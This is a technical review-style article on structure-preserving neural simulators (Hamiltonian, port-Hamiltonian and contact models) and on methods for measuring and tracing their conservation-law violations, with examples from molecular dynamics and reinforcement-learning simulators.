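When the training data contained velocities but no momenta, the learned functions matched the true ones only after rescaling by a factor of 0.357. Multiplying the mass, the potential and the input matrix by the same constant leaves the motion unchanged, so such data can't determine the units of the learned energy.

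In *Dissipative SymODEN* (Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty, 2020), the same researchers added a learned friction matrix, again in the form LLᵀ, and tested the model on four simulated systems with friction. The angle-aware network in their comparison has no Hamiltonian structure but correctly treats angles as points on a circle.

| System | Ordinary network | Angle-aware network | SymODEN | Dissipative SymODEN |
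|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, momentum data | 35.03 | not tested | 7.52 | 1.25 |
| Pendulum, velocity data | 2.01 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.13 |
| Pole hinged to a cart | 20.07 | 1.34 | 3.80 | 1.37 |
| Two-link pendulum | 5.12 | 4.87 | 5.27 | 0.81 |

The numbers are average test errors per trajectory, and their standard deviations are mostly larger than the averages. Adding the friction term reduced SymODEN's error on every system. The angle-aware network did as well as Dissipative SymODEN on the cart, but its error over longer runs without pushes was about seven times as large (60.1 against 8.3). On the first pendulum, Dissipative SymODEN had the lowest test error but its learned friction matrix didn't match the true one, so accurate predictions don't establish that a network has learned the friction correctly.

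### Joining components

Passivity carries over when components are joined. Take two port-Hamiltonian components and set u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁. The inputs supply a total power of

y₁ᵀu₁ + y₂ᵀu₂ = −y₁ᵀy₂ + y₂ᵀy₁ = 0.

Any energy that leaves one component enters the other, so H₁ + H₂ can only stay constant or fall. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) states more generally that connecting port-Hamiltonian systems in any way that preserves power produces another port-Hamiltonian system.

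For example, a mass on a spring can be treated as two connected components. The mass has energy p²/2, takes a force as input and outputs its velocity p. The spring has energy q²/2, takes a velocity as input and outputs its force q. Connecting them gives dp/dt = −q and dq/dt = p, the equations of the frictionless spring. If a programmer forgets the minus sign, the equations become dp/dt = q and dq/dt = p, whose solutions can grow exponentially.

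Neary and Topcu used this property to simulate systems they had not trained on. They trained a separate network on each of two masses, both with a spring and a damper whose force grows with the cube of velocity. Each dataset contained 100 simulated trajectories of 500 steps. To join the networks, the code adds their learned energies and places their J, R and G matrices side by side. It then adds an antisymmetric matrix C that describes the coupling.

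The joined model accurately predicted the coupled masses without any data from the coupled system. When Neary and Topcu treated C as unknown, they estimated it well from four single-step observations. They also connected ten copies of the trained networks in a chain and pushed one end back and forth, and the model reproduced the wave travelling along it. These tests were all simulations of small systems with a known J, so they don't show that the method works on real machines.

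Neary and Topcu also bound the error in the joined model's rates of change. The bound adds up the errors in each component, in the coupling and in the learned energy gradients. The gradient errors count for more when the coupling is strong. They need their own term because a component can predict its own motion perfectly with the wrong energy. For the spring with γ = 0.1, the function Ĥ = (q² + p² + 0.1qp)/2 combined with a suitable R̂ reproduces the true motion exactly, including the response to pushes. But its output is ŷ = p + 0.05q instead of the velocity p, so any component connected to it receives the wrong signal. The same would happen if a component's energy were in the wrong units. Comparing outputs with measurements would reveal both faults, and *Nonlinear port-Hamiltonian system identification from input-state-output data (ISO-pHNN)* (2025) describes a method for learning from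 such data.

The guarantee also assumes that components exchange signals continuously. Suppose separate programs simulate the mass and the spring and exchange outputs once every h units of time. Between exchanges, each program uses the last force or velocity it received, so p′ = p − hq and q′ = q + hp. This is the explicit Euler method, which at h = 0.1 increases the energy by 1 per cent at every step, even though each program solves its own component exactly.

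### Less structure can predict as well

On energy-conserving systems, much of the accuracy of Hamiltonian networks came from second-order structure, meaning that position changes at the rate of the velocity. Gruver and colleagues found the same on pendulums with drag. A neural ODE with only this structure built in matched SymODEN's accuracy with a fraction of the parameters and computation, while a Hamiltonian network without a forcing term fitted the data poorly.

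They then tested the networks on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots move under motor control and touch the ground. Each network trained on 40,000 sequences of three states and made predictions over 200 steps. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, because they had trouble fitting even the training data. Neural ODEs with second-order structure did best.

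These results favour the simpler network on accuracy alone, but second-order structure does not limit the system's energy. For example, a network could learn the acceleration −q + 0.01v for a spring. This has second-order structure and a small error, but the mass would gain energy forever without any input. A passive network's learned energy cannot grow without input, but the network is harder to train.

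### Collisions

When a ball hits the floor, its velocity changes from downward to upward almost instantly. A neural ODE can only approximate this with a very large acceleration over a very short time.

*Hybrid-time PINNs* (Tripathi and Raissi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, shows a related problem for physics-informed networks. These networks output the state as a function of time, and their training penalises violations of known equations of motion. The more closely such a network follows a jump, the larger the penalty must be. If the velocity changes by Δv in a time τ, the acceleration averages Δv/τ, so the integral of its square over that time is at least (Δv)²/τ, which grows without limit as τ shrinks. Tripathi and Raissi instead use a separate network for each interval between jumps, and train the networks together with the jump times. In a simulation of a robot pulling a tightly fitted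 pin out of a housing, the method found the number of jumps and estimated the two friction coefficients to within 0.1 and 1.7 per cent.

*Extending Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Differentiable Contact Models* (Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty, 2021) keeps an energy-conserving network for smooth motion and adds a separate calculation for collisions. After each time step, a collision detector checks for objects in contact. If it finds any, the program computes the jump in their velocities in two phases.

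1. In the compression phase, it chooses the impulses that leave the least kinetic energy. Objects may push but not pull, and the sideways impulse can't exceed the friction coefficient times the push.
2. In the restitution phase, it pushes the objects apart with at least a fraction of the compression impulse. This fraction, the coefficient of restitution, is 1 for a perfectly elastic collision.

Both phases are optimisation problems that software can differentiate, so the model can learn the two coefficients during training, along with the masses and the potential energy. The model learned the mass ratios of five bouncing objects from 800 five-step trajectories, getting 2.0001, 6.0036, 8.0014 and 10.0024 for true values of 2, 6, 8 and 10. It predicted better than the comparison networks on all eight tasks.

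Energy conservation now depends on learned coefficients as well as on the architecture. In three tasks with frictionless, elastic collisions, the model came close to conserving energy because it had learned almost exactly the right values. A variant with a slightly altered optimisation problem learned a little friction on two of the tasks and lost energy at every collision. Small errors in the coefficients also add up. If a ball should bounce elastically but the network has learned a restitution coefficient of 0.99, each bounce removes 2 per cent of its kinetic energy, and 50 bounces remove 63 per cent.

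The collision rule itself can also create energy. One common definition of restitution uses the velocities before and after impact, but it can increase the energy when, for example, a spinning gyroscope hits a wall. Zhong and colleagues therefore use impulses instead. Their method needs a collision detector from the start, and they describe it as far from practical use.

### Checking the assumption against data

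If the energy function H is known, a modeller can compute it along recordings made without inputs. A steady fall indicates friction. With inputs, the change in H should equal the energy supplied, and checking this requires measurements of force and velocity. The recordings also have to be long enough for the loss to show. With γ = 0.01, a swing shrinks by only 3 per cent in one oscillation, which noisy data could hide.

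Such a check can also reveal faults in simulated data. Zhong and colleagues plotted the energy of a simulated pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that the energy oscillated noticeably even though nothing was pushing the pendulum. The simulator's integrator caused the oscillation, so they replaced the integrator before training SymODEN.

If the energy function is unknown, the modeller can fit an unconstrained network F to the rates of change and test whether F is Hamiltonian. One possible test is the penalty that Gruver and colleagues used to make neural ODEs symplectic, which is zero only if F is Hamiltonian. The divergence of F, which is the trace of its matrix of derivatives, is also zero if F is Hamiltonian, but it is −γ for the spring with friction. With several coordinates, a zero trace does not prove that F is Hamiltonian, because friction in one coordinate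 can offset a spurious energy gain in another.

This test requires canonical momenta. A particle moving freely in a plane conserves energy, but it fails the test if the data give its distance and angle from a fixed point and the rates of change of both. The derivatives of a network fitted to noisy data are also less reliable than its predictions, so a small nonzero trace may only be an error in the fit.

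Another test for friction is to train a Hamiltonian network and a less constrained one on increasing amounts of data. If the system has friction, the Hamiltonian network's error on new data stops falling at a level set by the friction, while the other network's error can keep falling. No training is needed if recordings start from different states and all end at the same resting state, because Hamiltonian motion can't shrink a whole region of states to a single point.

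## How are violations measured and traced to a cause?

If a real system obeys a law, an examiner can measure in several ways how far a simulator departs from that law. A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Energy and momentum along a rollout

To test energy conservation, the examiner computes the true energy H at every step of a rollout and summarises the values H₀, H₁, …, H_N in two numbers. The drift is the slope of the straight line that best fits the energies over time. The spread is their standard deviation within the rollout,

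√[Σₙ (Hₙ − H̄)²/(N + 1)],

where H̄ is their mean.

Two faulty models of the spring show why both numbers matter. One has the spurious friction term −0.01p. The other is 10 per cent too stiff, so its energy rises and falls by 0.05. If both start at q = 1 with an energy of 0.5, their spreads over 10 units of time are about 0.014 and 0.018. Over 100 units, the friction model's spread grows to 0.09, while the stiff model's stays at 0.018. The friction model also has a drift of about −0.003 per unit of time, and the stiff model has almost none. Neither number would reveal the error in a simulator that conserves energy but runs at twice the correct speed.

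In molecular simulations, a thermostat often adds or removes heat, so the energy of the atoms should not stay constant. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) describes the usual remedy of tracking a quantity C that also counts the heat exchanged with the thermostat. If the forces are not conservative, they add energy at an average rate of ΔC/Δt.

Momentum conservation in an isolated system can be tested by measuring the size of the change in total momentum, Σpᵢ(t) − Σpᵢ(0), or of the sum of all predicted forces. A model can easily pass this test with poor forces. For example, ORB, a molecular model that predicts forces directly, subtracts the net force and torque from each prediction. This keeps total momentum constant, but the forces can still add or remove energy.

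### Symmetry and phase-space area

The equivariance error of a simulator f for a transformation g at a state x is

‖f(gx) − g·f(x)‖.

To test rotational symmetry, the examiner compares the prediction for a rotated input with the rotated prediction for the original input. *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) divides the squared difference by the squared size of the output, so the result doesn't depend on units. A single rotation may happen to give a small difference, so averaging over many is better. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) defines an average over all transformations in the group, which is zero only if the network is equivariant under almost all of them at that input.

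*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* uses infinitesimal transformations, measuring how quickly the equivariance error grows as a rotation angle increases from zero. This derivative obeys the chain rule, so it can be split into one contribution per layer to show which layers break the symmetry. It cannot detect a broken mirror symmetry, because no series of small rotations produces a reflection.

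An equivariance error also sets a minimum for the prediction error. Let F be the true dynamics, which obey the symmetry. Rotations don't change lengths, so the triangle inequality gives

‖f(gx) − g·f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(gx) − F(gx)‖ + ‖f(x) − F(x)‖.

If the equivariance error is 0.2, at least one of the two predictions is wrong by 0.1 or more, and the examiner can conclude this without knowing the correct value of either. A small equivariance error does not show that the predictions are accurate, since both could be wrong in the same way.

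To test symplecticity, the examiner computes ‖MᵀJM − J‖, where M is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one and J is the matrix from Hamilton's equations. With one position and one momentum, this measures how far the determinant of M is from 1, and so how much a step changes areas. For explicit Euler on the spring with h = 0.1, the determinant is 1.01. *Hamiltonian Matching for Symplectic Neural Integrators* (2024) notes that symplectic maps also preserve volume in phase space. Testing only volume is a weaker check in higher dimensions, because a map can preserve volume without being symplectic, for example by doubling areas in one position-momentum plane and halving them in another.

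### Work around a closed path

Suppose a particle of mass 1 moves in a plane under the force (−x, −y), which pulls it towards the origin like a spring. A direct-force model has learned

f = (−x + 0.1y, −y − 0.1x).

The extra part, (0.1y, −0.1x), pushes the particle clockwise around the origin. A conservative force does no net work around a closed path, so the examiner computes

W = ∮ f·dr.

On a clockwise unit circle, the spring part does no work. The extra part has size 0.1 and points along the path, so W = 0.1 × 2π ≈ 0.63. This energy gain is large, because a particle circling clockwise at radius 1 has a total energy of about 1. The gain also widens the orbit, which makes the next gain larger. Although the force is never wrong by more than 10 per cent, the energy grows by a factor of about 1.9 per turn and exceeds 500 times its starting value after ten turns.

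The result depends on the path. A particle circling anticlockwise loses energy, but W is zero on a straight path out from the origin and back, and on a figure of eight whose equal halves run in opposite directions.

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti also define a measure that needs no path. Let J now stand for the Jacobian of the forces, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the positions. If the forces come from a smooth potential, the entries of J are second derivatives of that potential with the sign reversed. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so J is symmetric. Its antisymmetric part is J_anti = (J − Jᵀ)/2, and the measure is

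λ = ‖J_anti‖/‖J‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part. In the example, J has rows (−1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −1), and J_anti has rows (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0). This gives λ = √0.02/√2.02 ≈ 0.1.

The same force has no equivariance error under rotations, because rotation leaves the extra swirling part unchanged. Reflection reverses the swirl, giving an error of 0.2 on the unit circle that a test of rotations alone would miss.

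λ can be restricted to one pair of atoms, which helps to locate a violation. It describes a single state, though, and computing the whole Jacobian takes up to 3N passes of automatic differentiation for N atoms. It also misses some faults entirely. When a molecular network's energy jumps as two neighbours swap ranks, λ is zero on both sides of the jump, but a closed path across it shows the energy gain. Drag depends on velocity, so it doesn't appear in derivatives with respect to position either.

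### How small a violation can a test detect?

A rollout combines the network's errors with the integrator's. Leapfrog with h = 0.1 changes the spring's energy by 0.25 per cent even with exact forces, so an examiner cannot attribute a variation of that size to the network. As a control, the examiner runs the true equations with the same integrator, step size and starting states, and measures the violation there too. Several control runs are better than one because the measured violation varies between runs.

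Measurement can add an error. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested MeshGraphNets, graph simulators that work on a mesh, on flow past a cylinder. In an incompressible fluid, the divergence of the velocity should be zero everywhere. But software can only estimate the divergence from values at mesh points, with an error roughly proportional to the size of the mesh cells. The reference data already had a noticeable divergence. Li and colleagues therefore postponed judging whether the network conserves mass. They checked only that its divergence was no worse than the reference data's, and it passed.

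### Small position errors and energy spread

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, applied an energy test to a diffusion model, a network that generates its output by removing random noise in stages. The work is an unreviewed preprint from a Yale course, with one training run per condition. The model predicted how a state changes in 0.005 seconds, and each rollout had 200 steps. To help the model conserve energy, Bukowski and colleagues gave it a learned invariant as an extra input and, after each step, adjusted the state to bring a separately learned energy back towards its initial value.

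| System | Mean squared rollout error | Energy spread, true data | Energy spread, rollouts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in flight | 0.0018 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0064 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 | 23,000 |

They conclude that a low rollout error doesn't show that a model conserves energy, and that researchers should measure the two separately. The ratios overstate the problem, however, because the true data conserve energy almost exactly, which makes the denominators tiny. The pendulum's initial energies range from about −9.8 to 4.5, so a spread of 0.023 is only 0.2 per cent of that range.

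A spread of this size is also unsurprising given the rollout error. The pendulum's typical state error is about 0.02, the square root of 0.00034. An error of 0.02 in the angle alone changes the energy by about 0.09 when the pendulum is half a radian from its lowest point. The rollouts last only one second, or half a swing, which is too short to tell a steady drift from a bounded oscillation. The experiment does show that nudging states towards a learned energy failed to hold the true energy constant.

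### Finding a conserved quantity from trajectories

All of these energy tests require a formula for H. When the formula is unknown, researchers can try to learn a conserved quantity from trajectories. A common method trains a network to output a number that changes as little as possible along each trajectory. A network that gives the same output for every state would do this perfectly, so the loss also requires the number to differ between trajectories.

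Bukowski and colleagues trained such a network on the same three systems and compared its output with the true energy. The squared correlation, R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match, was 0.711 for the ball, 0.0006 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring. R² rose to at least 0.996 on all three when they added a weak training signal from the true energy at the start of each trajectory, but that signal requires the formula the method was supposed to replace.

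A quantity that stays constant along each trajectory need not be the energy H, since functions of H are conserved too. If the energies in the data lie symmetrically around a value c, then (H − c)² is constant along every trajectory but has zero correlation with H. For the ball in flight, horizontal velocity is also constant. The loss may also have been too weak, since it compared only consecutive states. The spring's position changes by at most 1.6 per cent of its amplitude in each 0.005-second step, so even the position looks nearly constant in that comparison.

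Short recordings can also make a locally constant quantity look like a global conservation law, a problem that *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) addresses. Near any state that is not at rest, a smooth system with n state variables has n − 1 independent functions that stay constant for a while, even if it has friction. On a spring with weak friction γ, the distance r from the origin of the phase plane shrinks roughly as e^(−γt/2), while the state turns through an angle φ = t, so r·e^(γφ/2) is almost constant. But after a full turn, φ has increased by 2π while the direction is the same, so this quantity is not a single-valued function of the state. Recordings shorter than one oscillation would not reveal that.

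The same paper surveys methods that find how many conserved quantities there are. Liu and Tegmark, for example, used the dimension of the set that a trajectory fills. The spring's phase space has two dimensions and each trajectory is a one-dimensional curve, so there is one conserved quantity. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) describes neural deflation, which requires the equations of motion and learns the quantities one at a time. Its loss penalises a new quantity if it is merely a function of those already found.

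On chaotic systems, networks can learn quantities that vary little but are not conserved. *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint, tries to prevent this by training ten networks from different starting weights and keeping the one whose output varies least. The program then converts that network to a formula, which it rejects if the value varies too much along trajectories or too little between them. Ray reports that the program found a law for all four test systems counted as having one and none for the other five. Those five include a double pendulum, which conserves energy if it has no friction. The program also used different sets of candidate terms for different systems, including logarithms for a predator-prey model whose conserved quantity contains them.

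### Testing without a known answer

Software engineers face a similar difficulty, called the test-oracle problem, when nobody knows a program's correct output. Metamorphic testing addresses it by running the program several times and checking a relation between the outputs, as the equivariance test does. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for x and π − x, whatever that result is.

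Li and colleagues argue that a relation needs checking before it is used to judge a network. It must have a physical or software basis, its preconditions must hold, the boundary conditions must still fit after the transformation, and the tolerance must exceed the measurement error. They rejected the zero-divergence test for air flowing past a wing at high speed because the air is compressible. Mirror symmetry held only approximately in the cylinder data, so they treated it as a stress test. One network had a median one-step error of about 2 per cent, but its violation of mirror symmetry was roughly ten times as large. If the symmetry were exact, an accurate network could violate it by that much only by doing badly on the mirrored inputs, which were unlike its training data.

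Li and colleagues also planted ten faults in the simulator's code to see which relations would fail. The divergence test responded to faults in boundary conditions and data scaling, and the symmetry test responded to mixed-up physical inputs and wrong mesh connections. Renumbering the mesh points revealed none of the faults, because none depended on the numbering. They present this pattern as suggestive, not as a validated way to locate faults.

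Testing an untrained copy of the network helps show whether a relation comes from the architecture or from training. If the relation holds with random weights, it comes from the architecture. *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* measured its equivariance errors this way, and *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) used random-weight controls for models of electricity grids.

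### Naming the broken relation

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in the unreviewed preprint *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, developed a test that identifies the violated relation and, in some cases, the wrong constant. They tried it on conventional simulators with planted faults, using their own versions of Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and Reacher (a two-link arm that moves its fingertip to a target).

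The test starts from a list of relations that the correct simulator satisfies, each written as a polynomial in the numbers that the simulator reports. Some polynomials must be zero in every state, such as cos²θ + sin²θ − 1, or the difference between the fingertip's reported position and the position computed from the joint angles. Others must stay constant along a trajectory, such as Acrobot's energy without a motor.

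The first stage, screening, computes a residual for each relation p. If p should be zero, the residual is the root-mean-square value of p divided by the typical size of its terms. If p should be constant, the standard deviation of p along a trajectory replaces the root-mean-square value. A statistical test then checks whether the residuals are larger than a healthy simulator's.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults. Seven were wrong constants, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0 or gravity of 9.81 instead of 9.8. Two changed the equations of motion, two changed the integrator or its step size, and four corrupted the reported numbers, for instance by swapping two of them. Two fault-free simulators with new random seeds served as controls. The baselines were two standard statistical comparisons, a neural classifier trained to tell two simulators apart, and a paired test that compares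 them state by state.

| Method | Faults detected, no noise | False alarms on 2 controls, no noise | Faults detected, noise 0.001 | Relations correctly named, without and with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel two-sample test | 12 | 1 | 6 | none |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 10 | 1 | 7 | none |
| Neural classifier | 12 | 1 | 8 | none |
| Paired difference | not possible | not possible | 15 | none |
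| Screening | 15 | 0 | 12 | 15 and 12 |

In the runs without noise, the two simulators started from different states. The first three baselines raised a false alarm on the fault-free Acrobot, because new starting states also change the distribution of the data. In the noisy runs, both simulators started from the same states, which the paired test requires. That test found every fault in these runs, including three that screening missed, but it could not identify a broken relation.

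Screening's advantage comes from the list of relations rather than from the statistics. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the residuals instead of the raw states, it identified the right relations for 14 of the 15 faults. The list doesn't have to be exact. Screening still located at least 14 faults when the coefficients were wrong by up to about one part in 10,000. When they were wrong by 10 per cent, it located only three to five faults but produced no false alarms.

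Samples from one trajectory are not independent, and treating them as if they were can raise the test's false-alarm rate. A version that split each trajectory into four blocks and counted each block as a separate sample had a false-alarm rate of 2.6 per cent on noisy Acrobot data, instead of the intended 1 per cent. Counting each whole trajectory as one sample gave a rate consistent with 1 per cent.

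The second stage, attribution, tries to identify which constant is wrong. The program recovers the altered relation from the faulty simulator's trajectories, then checks whether changing a single constant in the correct formula reproduces it. Without noise, it identified the right constant for all seven faults of this kind, with a relative error of at most about 10⁻⁷. It also correctly attributed none of seven other faults, such as a missing term in the equations, to a constant. The remaining fault broke a relation that contains no constants.

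Attribution is much more sensitive to noise than screening. With noise of 10⁻⁵, it identified only the two wrong link lengths on Reacher and could not identify any of the five constants that affect Acrobot's energy. Comparing states 50 steps apart instead of one had raised the tolerable noise about tenfold, because real changes build up over time while measurement noise does not. A neural network's prediction errors are usually far larger than 10⁻⁵ and don't correspond to a single wrong constant, so screening is more useful for learned simulators.

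If a motor drives the system, the test should use an energy balance that includes the motor's work and friction. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael recovered Acrobot's friction coefficients from such data to within 0.33 per cent in 14 of 15 settings. To do this, they had to average the power at the start and end of each step. When they used only the power at the start, they got a clear result in 2 of the 15 settings, with errors of up to 96 per cent.

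In one experiment, success at the task would not have revealed a wrong constant in the model. An agent learned faster to swing Acrobot upright when it received extra reward for approaching the energy of the upright position. It learned about as fast when that energy came from a model with one mass at twice the correct value.

### Step size and 350 pairs of releases

Acrobot's standard version takes steps of 0.2 seconds. With steps that long, the energy of a simulator with no faults drifts by 0.36 per cent over 100 seconds, and Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael could not use the energy test to locate even a 30 per cent error in a mass or a link length. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the drift fell to 0.0004 per cent and they could locate errors of 0.1 per cent. At the standard step size, the energy test cannot resolve a 1 per cent error in a link length, although the error is easy to see in other ways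 because it changes a joint's speed by up to 1.6 radians per second.

They also compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven environments from Gym, its successor Gymnasium and the physics simulator MuJoCo, giving both releases in each pair the same starting states and actions. They found no change in the dynamics. All 275 pairs that did not use MuJoCo agreed to the last bit, and most of the other 75 differed by no more than rounding error. As a control, they changed a mass in the standard Acrobot from 1.0 to 1.3, and the comparison detected the change.

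In 13 pairs, a double pendulum on a cart ended up in very different states. The difference after the first step was at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. In the two pairs that were traced, it grew tenfold about every 32 steps in one and every 42 in the other, as a rounding error does in a chaotic system. Someone who compared only the final states would have reported a change in the physics, so for chaotic systems the comparison has to use the first step.

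The audit found an inconsistency in Reacher. The reported fingertip position disagreed with the joint angles by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, while the cosines and sines in the same output satisfied cos² + sin² = 1 almost to the last digit. The code read the angles after each step but the fingertip position from an earlier stage of the same step. Adding one function call reduced the disagreement to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The error is too small to affect training, and a single overall score would have hidden it.

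### Does penalising violations improve predictions?

Developers can also train against violations that can be measured. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained 84 ordinary networks to predict Acrobot's motion, adding a penalty for violating the exact relations, with weights from 0 to 100. Without the penalty, rollouts stayed close to the true motion for an average of 45.9 steps.

No penalty weight increased the number of steps the model predicted accurately. The smallest weight, 0.001, reduced it by 0.1 steps, which is within the uncertainty. A weight of 10 reduced it by 20 steps, and a weight of 100 reduced it by 37. At 100, the one-step error was 64 times as large as without the penalty, yet violations over long rollouts fell by only 21 per cent. The penalty applied to single steps, while the violations accumulated over a hundred steps. Gruver and colleagues found a similar result when they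 penalised departures from symplecticity.

Correcting a violation at prediction time can work much better. *Introducing SINFONIA* (2026) describes networks that predict orbits in large steps. The program keeps the trained weights frozen and imposes one scalar condition, derived from the force law, on each output. This condition controls the one component of the error that grows steadily. On the test problem, it reduced the error over many steps by four orders of magnitude. Bukowski and colleagues also corrected their states after each step, but they used a learned energy and the correction was only approximate.

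Measured violations can still help rank simulators. Among Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's 12 networks trained without the penalty, one-step error on held-out data had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of accurate prediction, compared with 0.77 for violations. One-step error was the better guide, but it requires recordings of the true motion, whereas the violations were measured on the networks' own rollouts.

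## What have energy tests shown in molecular and weather models?

Most of the evidence on energy tests comes from molecular dynamics. A molecular dynamics program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and repeats this millions of times. Calculating the forces from quantum mechanics takes too long for such runs, so chemists train networks to predict them. The true forces derive from a potential energy, so the total energy of an isolated system must stay constant. Chemists can also compare two versions of nearly the same network to see what conservation contributes. A conservative version derives its forces from a learned energy, while a direct-force version predicts the forces without computing an energy first.

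### The cost of deriving forces

Direct-force models are popular because they are fast. A conservative network computes the energy, then works backwards through its layers to differentiate it and get the forces. This backward pass needs one extra multiplication of the same size for each layer that multiplies its input by fixed weights, and two for each layer that multiplies two intermediate results together, as a transformer's attention layers do. Bigi and colleagues estimate in *The dark side of the forces* that derived forces take two to three times as much computation as direct ones. For 64 water molecules, the conservative version of their PET network needed 19.4 milliseconds per step and the direct version 8.6. Simulating a nanosecond in steps of half a femtosecond would take about 11 hours with the conservative version and 5 hours with the direct one.

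The review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gives the same range for the computation required. It also reports that direct-force models sometimes have lower benchmark errors, perhaps because they can fit forces and energies independently.

On the water data, however, the direct version of PET had a force error about 30 per cent higher than the conservative version's. One likely reason is that forces derived from the energy use information from further away. Moving an atom changes its neighbours' energies, which also depend on the neighbours' own neighbours. A direct prediction uses only the information that has reached the atom through message passing. Adding a third round of message passing cut the direct version's error from 32.8 to 24.3 meV per ångström, but cut the conservative version's only from 20.8 to 18.6.

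### Liquid water at constant energy

Bigi and colleagues first measured λ, the relative asymmetry of the force derivatives, on a few water structures. λ runs from 0 to 1, and it was 0.004 for the direct version of PET, 0.015 for ORB, 0.017 for Equiformer and 0.032 for SOAP-BPNN, a simpler and less accurate network. By this measure, all four models look almost conservative.

They then simulated liquid water without a thermostat. With the conservative PET, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With the direct version, it rose at about 7 degrees per picosecond, and with ORB about ten times faster. At the direct PET's rate, water that starts at 300 kelvin would pass its normal boiling point after about 10 picoseconds. To keep the heating below one degree per nanosecond, the direct PET's drift would have to be about 7,000 times smaller.

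ORB is a general-purpose model that was not trained on these water data, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. But ORB and Equiformer also heated graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium, while two conservative general-purpose models kept the temperatures of these materials stable.

λ predicts the heating only roughly. Equiformer and ORB have almost the same λ, yet water heated about as slowly with Equiformer as with the direct PET. The work around a single closed path is no better a guide. When Bigi and colleagues turned and deformed one water molecule and then returned it to its starting position, the net work was 15 meV for ORB and 132 meV for the direct PET, although ORB heats water much faster.

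The overall λ can also be small even when relative errors between distant atoms are large. For atoms about 6 ångströms or more apart, the antisymmetric part of the force derivatives is comparable in size to the derivatives themselves. Slow, collective motions depend on these weak long-range interactions, so non-conservative forces can distort those motions more than they distort the vibration of a single bond.

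### What a thermostat can repair

Many simulations use a thermostat to hold the temperature constant, which could also remove the spurious heat. Bigi and colleagues tested a local thermostat, which adjusts each atom's velocity separately and partly at random, and a global one, which multiplies all velocities by the same factor. A shorter coupling time makes the thermostat act more strongly. The table shows how far the average temperatures were from the 300 kelvin target.

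| Model | Thermostat | Coupling time (fs) | All atoms (K) | Hydrogen (K) | Oxygen (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET, direct | local | 1,000 | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
| PET, direct | local | 100 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| PET, direct | local | 10 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PET, direct | global | 10 | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| ORB, direct | global | 10 | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |
| PET, conservative | global | 10 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

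A strong local thermostat holds the temperature steady but disturbs the molecules' motion. It slowed diffusion by a factor of about 1.5 at a coupling time of 100 femtoseconds and about 5 at 10 femtoseconds. Diffusion rates from such a run are therefore wrong, and the simulation needs more steps to sample the same range of arrangements, which can cancel the speed advantage of predicting forces directly.

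The global thermostat barely disturbs the motion and keeps the average temperature almost right. But the spurious forces heat one element and cool the other, which cannot happen in equilibrium, and the thermostat cannot correct this because it scales all velocities by the same factor. The same fault appeared when the program rescaled all velocities after each step to keep the total energy constant. Constant total energy is therefore weak evidence about a simulator if the program enforces it.

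Non-conservative forces also cause trouble in geometry optimisation, which moves atoms until the forces on them vanish. If the forces don't come from an underlying energy, the atoms can follow them around a loop indefinitely. With a strict convergence criterion, the non-conservative model ORB succeeded on 9 per cent of liquid-water structures and 1 per cent of small organic molecules, compared with 83 and 94 per cent for the conservative model MACE. The two versions of PET were much closer to each other, at 52 and 58 per cent on liquid water.

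### Conservative forces every eighth step

Bigi and colleagues recommend training one network to output both direct and conservative forces. In a simulation, the direct forces move the atoms at every step. Every eighth step, the program also computes the conservative forces and corrects the velocities for the difference between the two.

If a conservative evaluation takes F times as long as a direct one, the hybrid's average step takes 1 + (F − 1)/8 times as long as a direct step. The measured times for the combined network give F ≈ 2.7, which implies a slowdown of 21 per cent. Bigi and colleagues report about 20 per cent, which makes the hybrid more than twice as fast as a fully conservative run. With the global thermostat, the hybrid's hydrogen and oxygen temperatures were within 0.1 kelvin of the target, and its results were almost indistinguishable from the conservative model's.

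The shadow-Hamiltonian argument does not apply to this method, because neither the direct forces nor the corrections are gradients of an energy. The evidence that the hybrid conserves energy therefore comes from experiments, and the results depend on how often the program applies the correction.

*Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026), by other researchers, describes a direct-force network for use in a multiple time-stepping scheme. The network keeps rotation equivariance and predicts equal and opposite forces between each pair of atoms.

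### Which design choices fail an energy test?

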